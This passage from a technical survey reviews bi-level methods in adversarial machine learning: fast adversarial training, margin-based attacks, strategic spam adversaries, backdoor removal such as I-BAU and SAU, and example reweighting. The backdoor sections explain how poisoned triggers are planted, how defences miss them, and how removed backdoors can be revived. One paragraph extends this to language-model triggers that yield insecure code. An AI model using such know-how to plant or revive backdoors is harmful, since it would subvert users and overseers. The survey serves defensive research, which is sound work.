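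If the sign of the gradient replaces the gradient itself, the same formula gives the attack in Fast-AT, an earlier method that takes one large step from a random starting point. The attacker's response then drops out of the outer gradient, as it does when unrolling a sign-based optimiser. In Fast-BAT it remains, and the hypergradient is:

∇θ ℓ − (1/λ) (∇²θδ ℓatk) M ∇δ ℓ

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every colour value strictly inside its limits and a 0 for every clipped value. Clipped values contribute nothing to the second term because a small change in θ leaves them at the limit. In the numerical example, the value that shifted by 5/255 contributes and the value at 8/255 does not. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian reduces to dividing by λ because the inner objective has curvature λ in every direction.

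In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the constraints alone make the second term necessary, even when the attacker's loss is exactly −ℓ. But if the attack reaches the true maximum, the second term is zero by Danskin's theorem. The term is nonzero in Fast-BAT because δ* maximises only an approximation of the loss, so the true loss still has a nonzero gradient with respect to the unclipped entries of δ*.

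Since ℓatk = −ℓ, the second term equals the gradient of (1/2λ)‖M∇δ ℓ‖² with δ* and M held fixed. It therefore acts like a penalty on how steeply the loss rises with the colour values that have not reached their limits. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that Fast-BAT's gradient alignment stays close to Fast-AT-GA's, although Fast-BAT has no explicit alignment penalty.

Fast-BAT departs from the exact hypergradient in two ways. The exact hypergradient would give both terms the same learning rate, but at 8/255, Fast-BAT's published settings make the rate for the second term about half a per cent of the rate for the first. The formula also treats the reference point z as fixed, although z comes from a gradient step that depends on θ. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point or its neighbourhood, under assumptions about the bias of the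 gradient estimates.

### What Fast-BAT gains

The 2023 tutorial by Zhang and colleagues compares Fast-BAT on CIFAR-10 with BackSmooth and the two Fast-AT methods, which are also fast but do not use a bi-level formulation. Each figure is the average of ten runs of 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network. The training and test budgets are the same.

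| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 75.3 |
| BackSmooth | 79.31% | 44.55% | 64.88% | 15.47% | 60.6 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 61.4 |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT is 3.32 percentage points more robust than Fast-AT, but each epoch takes 2.7 times as long. BackSmooth takes almost the same time as Fast-BAT, and Fast-BAT is 0.64 points more robust, a difference of 64 of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.2 points for both methods, so this small difference is probably real.

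Fast-BAT's advantage is clearer at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Fast-AT becomes unstable, with a standard deviation of more than 7 points in clean accuracy. Fast-AT-GA comes within a point of Fast-BAT's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is almost 10 points lower. BackSmooth is closer on clean accuracy but 3.32 points behind on robust accuracy.

An appendix to the 2022 paper compares Fast-BAT with two other methods. ATTA, which reuses alterations from earlier epochs, reached 44.61% under AutoAttack at 8/255 but fell to 0% at 16/255. Training with seven-step PGD reached 47.05% at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 81.43%. It beat Fast-BAT on both measures but took about six times as long. At 16/255, its robust accuracy (22.99%) was higher than Fast-BAT's, but its clean accuracy (61.55%) was lower. So compared with training on a longer attack, Fast-BAT mainly saves time and is somewhat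 less robust.

Results on other datasets are similar. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Fast-BAT scored 17.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 17.13% for BackSmooth and 12.31% for Fast-AT. On the much larger ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, Fast-BAT scored 44.64% under PGD, compared with 43.43% for Fast-AT.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by building alterations on other, undefended networks and applying them to Fast-BAT models. The models' accuracy was between 78% and 80% under these alterations, compared with 48.67% when the attack used the model's own gradients. If masking were strong, one would expect the alterations built on other networks to do more damage.

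Fast-BAT stayed ahead of Fast-AT when the attack was stronger than the one simulated in training. Models trained with Fast-BAT at a budget of 8/255 kept 11.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 7.91% for Fast-AT. However, doubling the attack budget removed about three quarters of the Fast-BAT model's robust accuracy. Training at 16/255 raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 18.79% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 points.

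### Keeping the inner problem from collapsing

Another way to prevent catastrophic overfitting is to reuse an older alteration when the new one fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, do this with FGSM-PCO. The algorithm stores each altered image from the previous epoch and computes a new FGSM step s from there. If p is the model's confidence in the correct class after that step, the training image is:

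x_train = x_old + 2(1 − p)s

When the new step works and p falls to 0.3, the algorithm applies 1.4 times the step. When the step fails and p is 0.95, it applies a tenth of it, so the training image stays close to the older alteration. An extra loss term penalises inconsistent predictions on the different versions of the image.

In ten runs with a large network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, FGSM-PCO never collapsed. The next best method collapsed in six runs and Fast-AT in all ten. When Wang and colleagues switched to FGSM-PCO after other methods had collapsed, robust accuracy recovered.

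FGSM-PCO reached 56.32% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.19% for training with ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, PGD training did slightly better, with 48.77% against 48.04%. The main benefit of FGSM-PCO is again speed, since training took 60 minutes instead of 199. Wang and colleagues describe the method as bi-level, but it solves the ordinary min-max problem and computes no hypergradient. Its success is evidence that a working inner solver matters, but not that a bi-level formulation is needed.

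### The case for giving the attacker a different loss

FGSM-PCO's lead under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not aim to raise cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is the wrong goal for an attacker in both training and testing. They start from robust accuracy, which falls when an attacker makes the model misclassify an altered image. If both players could optimise the classification error directly, the attacker would maximise it and the defender would minimise it, so the min-max problem would be the right one.

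The error is either 0 or 1 for each image, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and gradient methods need a smooth substitute. The substitute needs to be an upper bound on the error, so that when the defender makes it small, the error must be small too. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is such a bound, because a misclassified image always has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69).

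The defender can minimise an upper bound on the error, because lowering the bound limits how large the error can be. The attacker wants to maximise the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises. It therefore needs to maximise a lower bound on the error, or a function with the same maximiser as the error. Because the attacker and defender need different losses, the problem is no longer min-max.

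Robey and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two sets of predicted probabilities. Take ten classes, with the first class correct, and set ε to 0.01 (here a small shift in probability, not the perturbation budget):

- Alteration A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, with a loss of −log 0.11 = 2.21.
- Alteration B gives the correct class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the others nothing. The prediction is wrong, with a loss of −log 0.49 = 0.71.

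An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B would have succeeded.

The general argument leaves out that, with ten classes, cross-entropy can mislead the attacker only when the largest loss within the budget is between 0.69 and 2.30. A correct prediction gives the correct class at least a tenth of the probability, so any loss above 2.30 guarantees an error. With two classes, both limits are 0.69 and the conflict disappears. The conflict can grow with the number of classes, because the upper limit is the logarithm of that number.

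Robey and colleagues also give a classifier in which the failure occurs. It computes three class scores, (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), from two input features and predicts the class with the largest score. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves it to (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct, with a loss of 0.97. Moving it to (0.57, −0.43) instead gives scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and a wrong prediction, but a loss of only 0.92.

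### The margin objective and BETA-AT

The replacement for cross-entropy is the margin, the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class:

Mj(θ, x + δ) = scorej − scorecorrect

The model misclassifies the image if the margin for any wrong class is positive. The attacker therefore finds the alteration that maximises the margin for each wrong class in turn, then keeps the one with the largest margin. If even that margin is negative, no permitted alteration can succeed. In the ten-class example, the largest margin, measured in probabilities, is −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the attacker correctly chooses B.

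The new objective corrects what the attacker maximises, but this guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum for every class, which no gradient method can ensure for a deep network.

Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT. For each image, BETA runs one search per wrong class. BETA-AT then minimises the cross-entropy on the most harmful alteration. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so a ten-step attack needs about 90 gradient computations per image instead of ten. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, it would need almost 10,000.

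The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the best and last checkpoints. The network is ResNet-18, which is similar in size to the one in the Fast-BAT tests. TRADES and MART refine adversarial training by changing the training loss, and APGD is PGD with automatic step sizes.

| Training method | Clean, best | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
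| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 49.08% | 41.12% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Ten-step BETA-AT loses only 0.28 points of accuracy under ten-step PGD attack between its best and last checkpoints, while PGD training loses 6.84. With early stopping, the two methods are nearly tied, and their best checkpoints differ by 0.04 points under APGD. BETA-AT has higher clean accuracy. Its 20-step version is the most robust in the table, but it needs about 18 times as many gradient computations per attack as ten-step PGD. The results don't include a measure of variation between runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

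The APGD figures understate the gap at the last checkpoint. The PGD-trained network scores higher under APGD than under plain PGD, so APGD missed some successful alterations. Each network's lowest score across all the attacks tested is a better estimate of its robustness. By that measure, ten-step BETA-AT leads PGD training by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and by 4.7 points at the last.

### What causes robust overfitting?

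Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy as the attacker's goal. However, their experiment changes the search as well as the loss, because BETA-AT searches in nine directions for every image. Running nine cross-entropy searches, one towards each wrong class, would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the wider search.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the training schedule also matters. Their ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 used cross-entropy for both players, yet robust accuracy fell only from 53.19% at the best checkpoint to 53.05% at the last. The run ended ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, which left little time for overfitting. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a different schedule, robust accuracy under PGD training fell from 15.35% to 7.05%. The choice of loss may contribute to robust overfitting, but a well-chosen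 schedule or early stopping can avoid much of the lost accuracy with far less computation.

The evidence for attacking the margin is stronger in testing than in training. Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps against nine of the leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench in 2023. Its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast. But the targeted version of APGD, which was already part of AutoAttack, came at least as close to AutoAttack's figures on every model. Attackers were therefore already using losses other than plain cross-entropy, and using a margin attack of this kind in training was the newer step.

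### Are these methods really bi-level?

Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT is only "pseudo-bilevel". In a strict bi-level problem, the outer variable θ fully determines the inner objective. Fast-BAT's inner objective also depends on the reference point z, which they identify with a random starting point, so the inner problem changes from one iteration to the next. They add that the formulation serves mainly to explain Fast-AT.

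One could define the outer loss as an average over random starting points. Each starting point then gives an inner problem with a single solution, and the algorithm samples one starting point at a time, just as ordinary training samples images. This answers the objection about randomness but does not justify treating z as fixed when it depends on θ.

BETA-AT's formulation is strictly bi-level, with a different loss for each player, but its algorithm updates θ as though the chosen alteration were fixed. Danskin's theorem does not justify this, because the attacker does not maximise the defender's loss. The resulting error comes only from colour values inside their limits, since values at their limits do not respond to small changes in θ. Robey and colleagues do not measure how large the error is.

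The nine leading models in the 2023 comparison, which include neither Fast-BAT nor BETA-AT, scored between 63.35% and 70.69% under AutoAttack. Those models came from work on generated training images, data augmentation, network architecture and the definition of robustness. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28%. Fast-BAT and BETA-AT were tested on much smaller networks, so their scores of around 45% are not directly comparable. Still, their gains over similar methods with early stopping are small compared with the gains the leading models have made by other means.

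### Adversaries who change their data after deployment

A spammer can rewrite an entire email after seeing which messages a filter blocks, so a small perturbation budget does not describe the threat. The spammer also cares more about profit than about the filter's overall error rate, so their goals are not exact opposites. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game in which the learner publishes a classifier and the adversary responds with new data.

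With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the adversary's choices, the two losses are:

outer loss F(θ, φ) = loss on the real data + loss on the adversary's data

inner loss f(θ, φ) = loss on the adversary's data with the labels swapped

Swapping the labels rewards the adversary when the classifier mistakes spam for legitimate email. Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic version of the problem, in which the adversary chooses the response worst for the learner when several are equally good for itself. A 2011 model by Brückner and Scheffer avoided such ties by penalising the adversary for every change to its data. With a convex loss, that penalty leaves a single best response, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide. Benfield and colleagues drop both the penalty and the convexity assumption.

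They represent each email by 1,000 yes-or-no features, which record whether it contains each of the 1,000 most common words. The adversary sets the probability that each word appears. To generate an email, the model draws a random number v between 0 and 1 for each word and includes the word if v exceeds a threshold β. A jump from no to yes has no useful gradient, so a smooth curve replaces it:

t(v) = ½[tanh(α(v − β)) + 1]

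The adversary controls the threshold β and the steepness α for every word.

Benfield and colleagues prove that the adversary's best response need not be unique. However, the tied settings of α and β in their proof generate the same email, so the learner's loss is the same for both, and the proof does not show that pessimism changes the outcome.

Their algorithm looks for a point where the outer loss is flat in θ, the inner loss is flat in φ, and the slope of the outer loss in φ is a multiple of the slope of the inner loss. These conditions give 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns, and the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard algorithm for least-squares problems, reduces the sum of the equations' squared errors. But if the inner loss is flat in φ, any multiple of its slope is zero, so the outer loss must be flat in φ too. The optimistic version leads to the same equations, so a solution may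 satisfy them without being the worst case for the learner.

The experiments test the classifier on data from later years, a more realistic test than repeating the simulated attack. One dataset has 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and the other has about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. Benfield and colleagues trained the classifier on the earliest 2,000 items in each dataset and compared it with ordinary logistic regression and the 2011 model, using a score that weights both classes equally.

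On the emails, the pessimistic classifier was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001 but better in later years. It beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003 for at least one setting of how much data the adversary could generate. On the reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, but the pessimistic classifier matched or beat it from 2007 for at least one setting, and beat it for all settings from 2012 to 2014. Small amounts of generated data, 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, worked best. Results for the best setting in each year are optimistic, because someone deploying a filter would have to choose the amount in advance.

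Later data can also differ because topics and vocabulary change, so the improvement does not prove that the model predicted how spammers would adapt. The results also depend heavily on where the algorithm starts, and Benfield and colleagues found them most consistent when the adversary's first emails resembled real ones. The steepness of the smooth curve may partly explain this sensitivity. At the starting value of α = 1,000, the curve is almost flat unless v is within about 0.01 of β, so many of the adversary's slopes are close to zero before it changes anything.

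## Removing hidden triggers from models trained on poisoned data

The spammers and image attackers described so far act on a finished model. Someone who can tamper with the training data acts before the model exists, which makes the attacker the leader. The attacker chooses the data, and the victim's training algorithm responds with a set of weights. With P for the poisoned examples and φ for the weights, the attacker's problem is:

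maximise A(φ(P)) over P, where φ(P) minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together

A measures the damage, which may be the error on all test items or only on items that contain a trigger.

It is hard to lower a model's overall accuracy by poisoning its training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, a University of Waterloo thesis, uses this formulation and finds neural networks much more robust than linear models to such poisoning. A backdoor is easier to plant, because training readily picks up a feature that always appears with the same label. In most of the experiments below, the researchers playing the attacker chose a fixed trigger in advance and relied on ordinary training to implant it, without solving the bi-level problem.

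Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, consider a defender who receives a trained model and has to repair it. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label, which is the class the trigger makes the model predict. The defender has some clean examples, but too few to train a good model from scratch.

### How I-BAU looks for a trigger

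The method that Zeng and colleagues propose is implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, or I-BAU. Its inner problem looks for a single pattern δ that misleads the model on many images, and its outer problem adjusts the weights θ so that no such pattern works:

minimise over θ the largest average of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over the clean images, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

Unlike in adversarial training, the search must find a single pattern that raises the loss on all images together, as a trigger would. The defender does not know the target label, so the search raises the loss on the correct labels.

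The limit C applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues set C to 10, which would let every colour value in a small CIFAR-10 image shift by about 46/255, almost six times the usual limit of 8/255. The search has to allow changes this large because a trigger can be conspicuous.

One round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start from δ = 0 and take gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping δ within the limit.
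2. Estimate how δ would respond to a change in θ. An iterative solver replaces the inverse Hessian and stops after five iterations, which amounts to about five terms of the Neumann series.
3. Add the resulting response term to the direct gradient.
4. Move θ one step in the direction that lowers the loss.

As in other min-max problems, the response term would be zero at an exact maximum inside the limit. Zeng and colleagues include it because the search stops before reaching the maximum. The gradient formula in Danskin's theorem does not require a convex loss, although they also argue that the theorem does.

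The formula for the response assumes that the loss is flat in δ, which is not true when the search stops early. The term then acts as a correction to δ. To first order, including it gives the gradient one Newton step from δ, at the point where the slope and curvature predict that the loss is flat.

Suppose the loss is θ² − ½(δ − 2θ)². At θ = 1, the worst pattern is δ = 2, and the worst-case loss has a slope of 2 in θ. If the search stops at δ = 1, the direct gradient is 0, so θ would not change. The response term adds the missing 2. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network, the step may lead to a flat point that is not a maximum.

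The accompanying theorem bounds the hypergradient's error and shows that this error shrinks as the inner search runs longer. But the theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in δ, whereas a maximisation needs it to be strongly concave, and a network's loss is generally neither.

### Attack success before and after I-BAU

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They poisoned 20% of the training images and gave the defender 5,000 clean ones. The triggers included a white square, a faint cartoon overlaid on the whole image, and patterns too weak to see. In the "all to all" attack, the white square causes the model to label each image as the class after its true one.

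| Trigger | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.28% → 12.30% | 84.94% → 83.35% | 99.18% → 3.32% | 97.69% → 99.38% |
| Overlaid cartoon | 99.78% → 12.96% | 84.82% → 82.30% | 99.91% → 5.01% | 97.44% → 98.89% |
| Invisible, few pixels | 100% → 9.54% | 85.36% → 84.08% | 100% → 0.42% | 97.72% → 99.24% |
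| Invisible, spread out | 100% → 7.48% | 85.26% → 83.48% | 99.91% → 0.45% | 97.57% → 97.75% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.24% → 18.30% | 85.34% → 83.46% | 99.89% → 0.22% | 97.87% → 98.96% |
| Optimised square | 99.66% → 9.82% | 84.76% → 83.18% | 99.98% → 5.11% | 98.12% → 99.04% |
| Optimised watermark | 99.96% → 3.42% | 84.92% → 83.58% | 100% → 2.55% | 97.84% → 99.44% |
| All to all | 85.02% → 10.46% | 86.38% → 80.34% | 95.42% → 0.04% | 97.10% → 99.13% |

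On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as the level of random guessing. They recorded the CIFAR-10 results when I-BAU's clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the best rival defence. Someone using I-BAU alone could not apply this stopping rule. On GTSRB they ran I-BAU for a fixed 100 rounds, and clean accuracy rose because the defender's images served as extra training data.

The method also worked with far fewer clean images. Against the watermark on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to 5.20% using 500 images, with a clean accuracy of 80.07%. With 100 images, attack success was 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell to 76.9%, eight points below the poisoned model's.

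I-BAU usually needed one round for a single trigger. With seven triggers and seven target labels, it needed more than 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. I-BAU took about seven seconds on average to bring attack success below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for the fastest competing method on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary adversarial training with a universal pattern was much less stable than I-BAU, and its attack success rate fell slowly and erratically over 20 runs. However, that method also searches differently. It computes an alteration for each image and adds them up, so they can cancel out. The comparison therefore does not show how much of I-BAU's stability comes from the response term. Running I-BAU with its search unchanged but without the response term would show this.

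### Unlearning the mistakes that two models share

A pattern that misleads a model may be unrelated to its backdoor. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) narrow the search by comparing the model under repair with the original poisoned model. A trigger leads the poisoned model to the target label and, if it still works after the repair, leads the repaired model to the same label. The defender therefore only needs to correct the model's response to patterns that push both models to the same wrong class.

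Their method, SAU, searches for a separate alteration for each image. The inner objective rewards alterations that raise the cross-entropy of both models and penalises differences between their predictions. The outer problem minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus this term for each altered image:

−log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the poisoned model's wrong answer. Suppose the poisoned model classifies an altered image of a cat as a truck. If the repaired model gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the term is 2.3. If that probability is 0.1, the term is only 0.11, even if the repaired model now classifies the image as a dog.

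Wei and colleagues prove that the risk from shared mistakes is a tighter upper bound on the backdoor's success than the risk from all adversarial alterations. The proof assumes that the permitted alterations include the trigger. It also concerns classification errors, which the algorithm replaces with smooth losses.

Like BETA-AT, SAU gives the two players different losses but leaves the response term out of its updates.

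The comparison with other defences uses code from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. In this comparison, 10% of the training data is poisoned, and the clean set is 5% as large as the training set. The table averages results over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-pruning, the closest of these methods to plain fine-tuning, removes units that seem to carry the backdoor and then fine-tunes on clean images. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and trains the model to ignore the suspicious ones.

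| Defence | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean, Tiny ImageNet | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04% | 96.91% | 56.28% | 99.06% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.75% | 52.31% | 52.44% | 74.48% |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.57% | 29.96% | 53.18% | 38.78% |
| I-BAU | 88.87% | 15.32% | 52.62% | 84.18% |
| SAU | 90.41% | 2.51% | 52.51% | 14.62% |

Fine-pruning preserves accuracy but leaves much of the backdoor in place. Clean images contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them does little to change how the model responds to one. I-BAU performs well on CIFAR-10 but worse than fine-pruning on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU with the benchmark's recommended settings, and tuning it for the larger images might have helped.

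I-BAU was also less effective in these tests against backdoors whose trigger differs from image to image. Zeng and colleagues had used it to cut such an attack's success rate from 99.20% to 9.58%, but in the new tests the same kind of attack still succeeded 63.36% of the time after I-BAU. The method searches for one pattern common to all images, so it is not guaranteed to find a trigger that varies.

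Wei and colleagues then replaced each half of SAU in turn with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. Against the overlaid-image trigger on Tiny ImageNet, full SAU left attack success at 1.02% and clean accuracy at 51.47%. With the ordinary search, attack success rose to 69.22%, so the shared search removes the backdoor. With the ordinary outer loss, attack success stayed low, at 1.77%, but clean accuracy fell to 38.35%, which shows that the new outer loss preserves accuracy.

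Even when the attack success rate is low, a trigger can still make the model misclassify images, though rarely as the class the attacker chose. In the main Tiny ImageNet test against the same trigger, SAU reduced attack success to 0.06%, but the model classified only 25.27% of triggered images correctly, half its accuracy on clean ones.

### Triggers that the search misses

The average result for SAU on Tiny ImageNet obscures an almost complete failure against one attack. WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern, kept a success rate of 85.75%, while the other five attacks averaged 0.4%. SAU's search allowed each colour value to shift by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but WaNet's largest shift averaged 0.348. On CIFAR-10, where that shift averaged 0.172, SAU reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.02%. Without knowing the trigger, a defender cannot tell whether it falls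 within the search limit.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested a defence that assumes the trigger is known. They added the real trigger to some of the clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this "exact purification" reduced attack success from 99.09% to 1.34% on average, with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. The outer problem of removing the backdoor becomes easy once the inner problem of finding the trigger is solved. Defenders don't know the trigger in practice, but the experiment gives a standard for judging defences that have to estimate it.

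### Backdoors that return

I-BAU comes close to that standard if judged only by attack success. Min and colleagues measured attack success rates between 1.61% and 5.77% for four triggers on the same kind of network. They then trained the repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label. The table shows the results.

| Model | White or checkered square | Overlaid noise | Image-specific pattern | Correctly labelled poison |
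|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU, before retraining | 1.61% | 5.77% | 1.63% | 2.49% |
| I-BAU, after retraining | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| Exact purification, after retraining | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| Never poisoned, after retraining | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |

Any network can learn a new backdoor from enough poisoned examples, but the last row shows that a model without the backdoor barely learned it from so few. The repaired models must therefore have kept something of the original backdoor. The other four defences tested, including one that reconstructs triggers, failed in a similar way.

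The effect depends on the network. On the larger ResNet-50, two of the four backdoors returned only to 17.94% and 23.73% after I-BAU, while the other two exceeded 90%. The retraining data also contained the trigger, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning on clean data would revive a backdoor.

An attacker can also reactivate a removed trigger without changing the repaired model's weights. Min and colleagues trained a small network to alter triggered images further, by up to 16/255, so that the repaired model responds to them as its retrained copy would. This raised attack success by 66 points on average. However, the method requires a retrained copy to imitate, and alterations built against one defence averaged only 32.1% success against the others.

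To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the poisoned one. After the usual defences, attack success passed 20% once the poisoned model made up more than half of the blend, whereas after exact purification it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The usual defences had left models closer to the poisoned one, in the sense that a smaller shift back towards its weights revived the backdoor.

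Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), computes each gradient at a point slightly back towards the poisoned model and applies it to the current weights. The model therefore has to resist the trigger at that point too. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, so it does not need the real one. After retraining, attack success averaged 4.55% on the ResNet-18 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, PAM used different step sizes for different triggers, but a defender would not know which trigger to prepare for. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold, and they found little sensitivity to step size above a certain value. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* also describes the protection from current methods as superficial. It uses the way networks forget old tasks as they learn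 new ones to derive conditions for removing a backdoor completely, and proposes a method, BI-BAU, on that basis.

All the measurements above come from image classifiers. Min and colleagues leave language models to future work, including a similar test for methods that remove knowledge. The search would have to change because a text trigger consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradient steps cannot change a token slightly, as they can a colour value. A defender could search over the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but a harmful vector may not correspond to any text that a person could type. The attacker may also want a kind of answer, such as insecure code, instead of one fixed class.

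### Preparing for poison with a third level

I-BAU and SAU repair a model after the damage. A learner could instead anticipate the poisoner while choosing how to train, which adds a level to the problem. Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021), in *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, set it up for linear regression:

- the learner chooses the regularisation strength λ, which controls how strongly training favours small weights, to minimise the error on validation data;
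- the poisoner sees λ and alters the training inputs to maximise the training error, minus a penalty for large alterations;
- training fits the weights to the altered data.

The method unrolls both lower levels, nesting the training runs inside the attack because each step of the poisoner has to account for how training responds. Sato and colleagues prove that if each lower level has a unique solution, the solutions of the unrolled problem approach those of the original as the number of steps grows. Most neural networks don't meet this condition. They also prove that their gradient method approaches a stationary point of the unrolled problem. The computation required grows with the product of the numbers of steps at each level.

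Sato and colleagues used 40 training rows from each of four small datasets, with 30 steps for the poisoner and three for training. They compared their three-level model with a two-level version that has no poisoner. After they added random noise to the test inputs, the three-level model had a mean squared error of 0.860 on diabetes data, compared with 1.057 for the two-level model. On Boston house prices the errors were 0.433 and 0.490, and on two wine datasets they differed by about 1%.

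None of these tests involved poisoned training data, so they measure tolerance of noisy inputs, not resistance to the modelled attacker. The rule for stopping training also used the test error, which a learner would not have. Sato and colleagues standardised the outcomes, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The two-level model did worse than that on the diabetes data, which makes it a weak baseline.

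### Training with malicious participants

In federated learning, many participants train models together without pooling their data, and some may send harmful updates. In *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization*, García Trillos, Akash and colleagues (2024) treat defence against these updates as a bi-level problem and solve it with a population of candidate models. In consensus-based methods, the candidates repeatedly move towards a weighted average that favours the better ones, with some random exploration. The second level adds another criterion for choosing among candidates that already do well on the training loss, so the method can discount malicious ones.

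García Trillos and colleagues prove that the basic method, CB²O, converges to a global solution even with malicious participants. The proof applies in the limit of an infinitely large population of candidates, where random differences between them average out. The evidence for FedCB²O, the practical version for groups of participants with different kinds of data, comes from simulations. These support its resistance to label flipping, in which malicious participants train on wrong labels. A backdoor is a subtler attack that other participants are less likely to notice, because it leaves accuracy on ordinary data almost unchanged.

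## Learning which training examples to trust

Large training sets contain mistakes that nobody planted. Labels taken from the text around an image are often wrong, some groups of people appear too rarely, and collections of chat transcripts include harmful answers. Example reweighting uses a small set of trusted examples to decide how much each of the others should count. The outer problem sets a weight for every training example, and the inner problem trains the model on the weighted data. The outer loss is the trained model's loss on the trusted examples, known as the clean validation set:

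minimise over w ≥ 0 the average validation loss at φ(w), where φ(w) minimises w₁ℓ₁(φ) + w₂ℓ₂(φ) + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, ℓᵢ is the loss on that example, and φ contains the network's parameters. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) excludes negative weights because they would train the network to increase its loss on those examples, which tends to make training unstable.

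### How a wrong label loses its weight

Suppose a model predicts y = φx, with the loss ½(φx − y)², and the true rule is y = x. The training set has two correct points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and one mislabelled point, (1, −1). With equal weights, training gives φ = 0.67. The validation set is a single clean point, (3, 3). Any weighting that gives zero weight to the mislabelled point and positive weight to the correct ones results in φ = 1 and a validation loss of zero, so all such weightings solve the bi-level problem.

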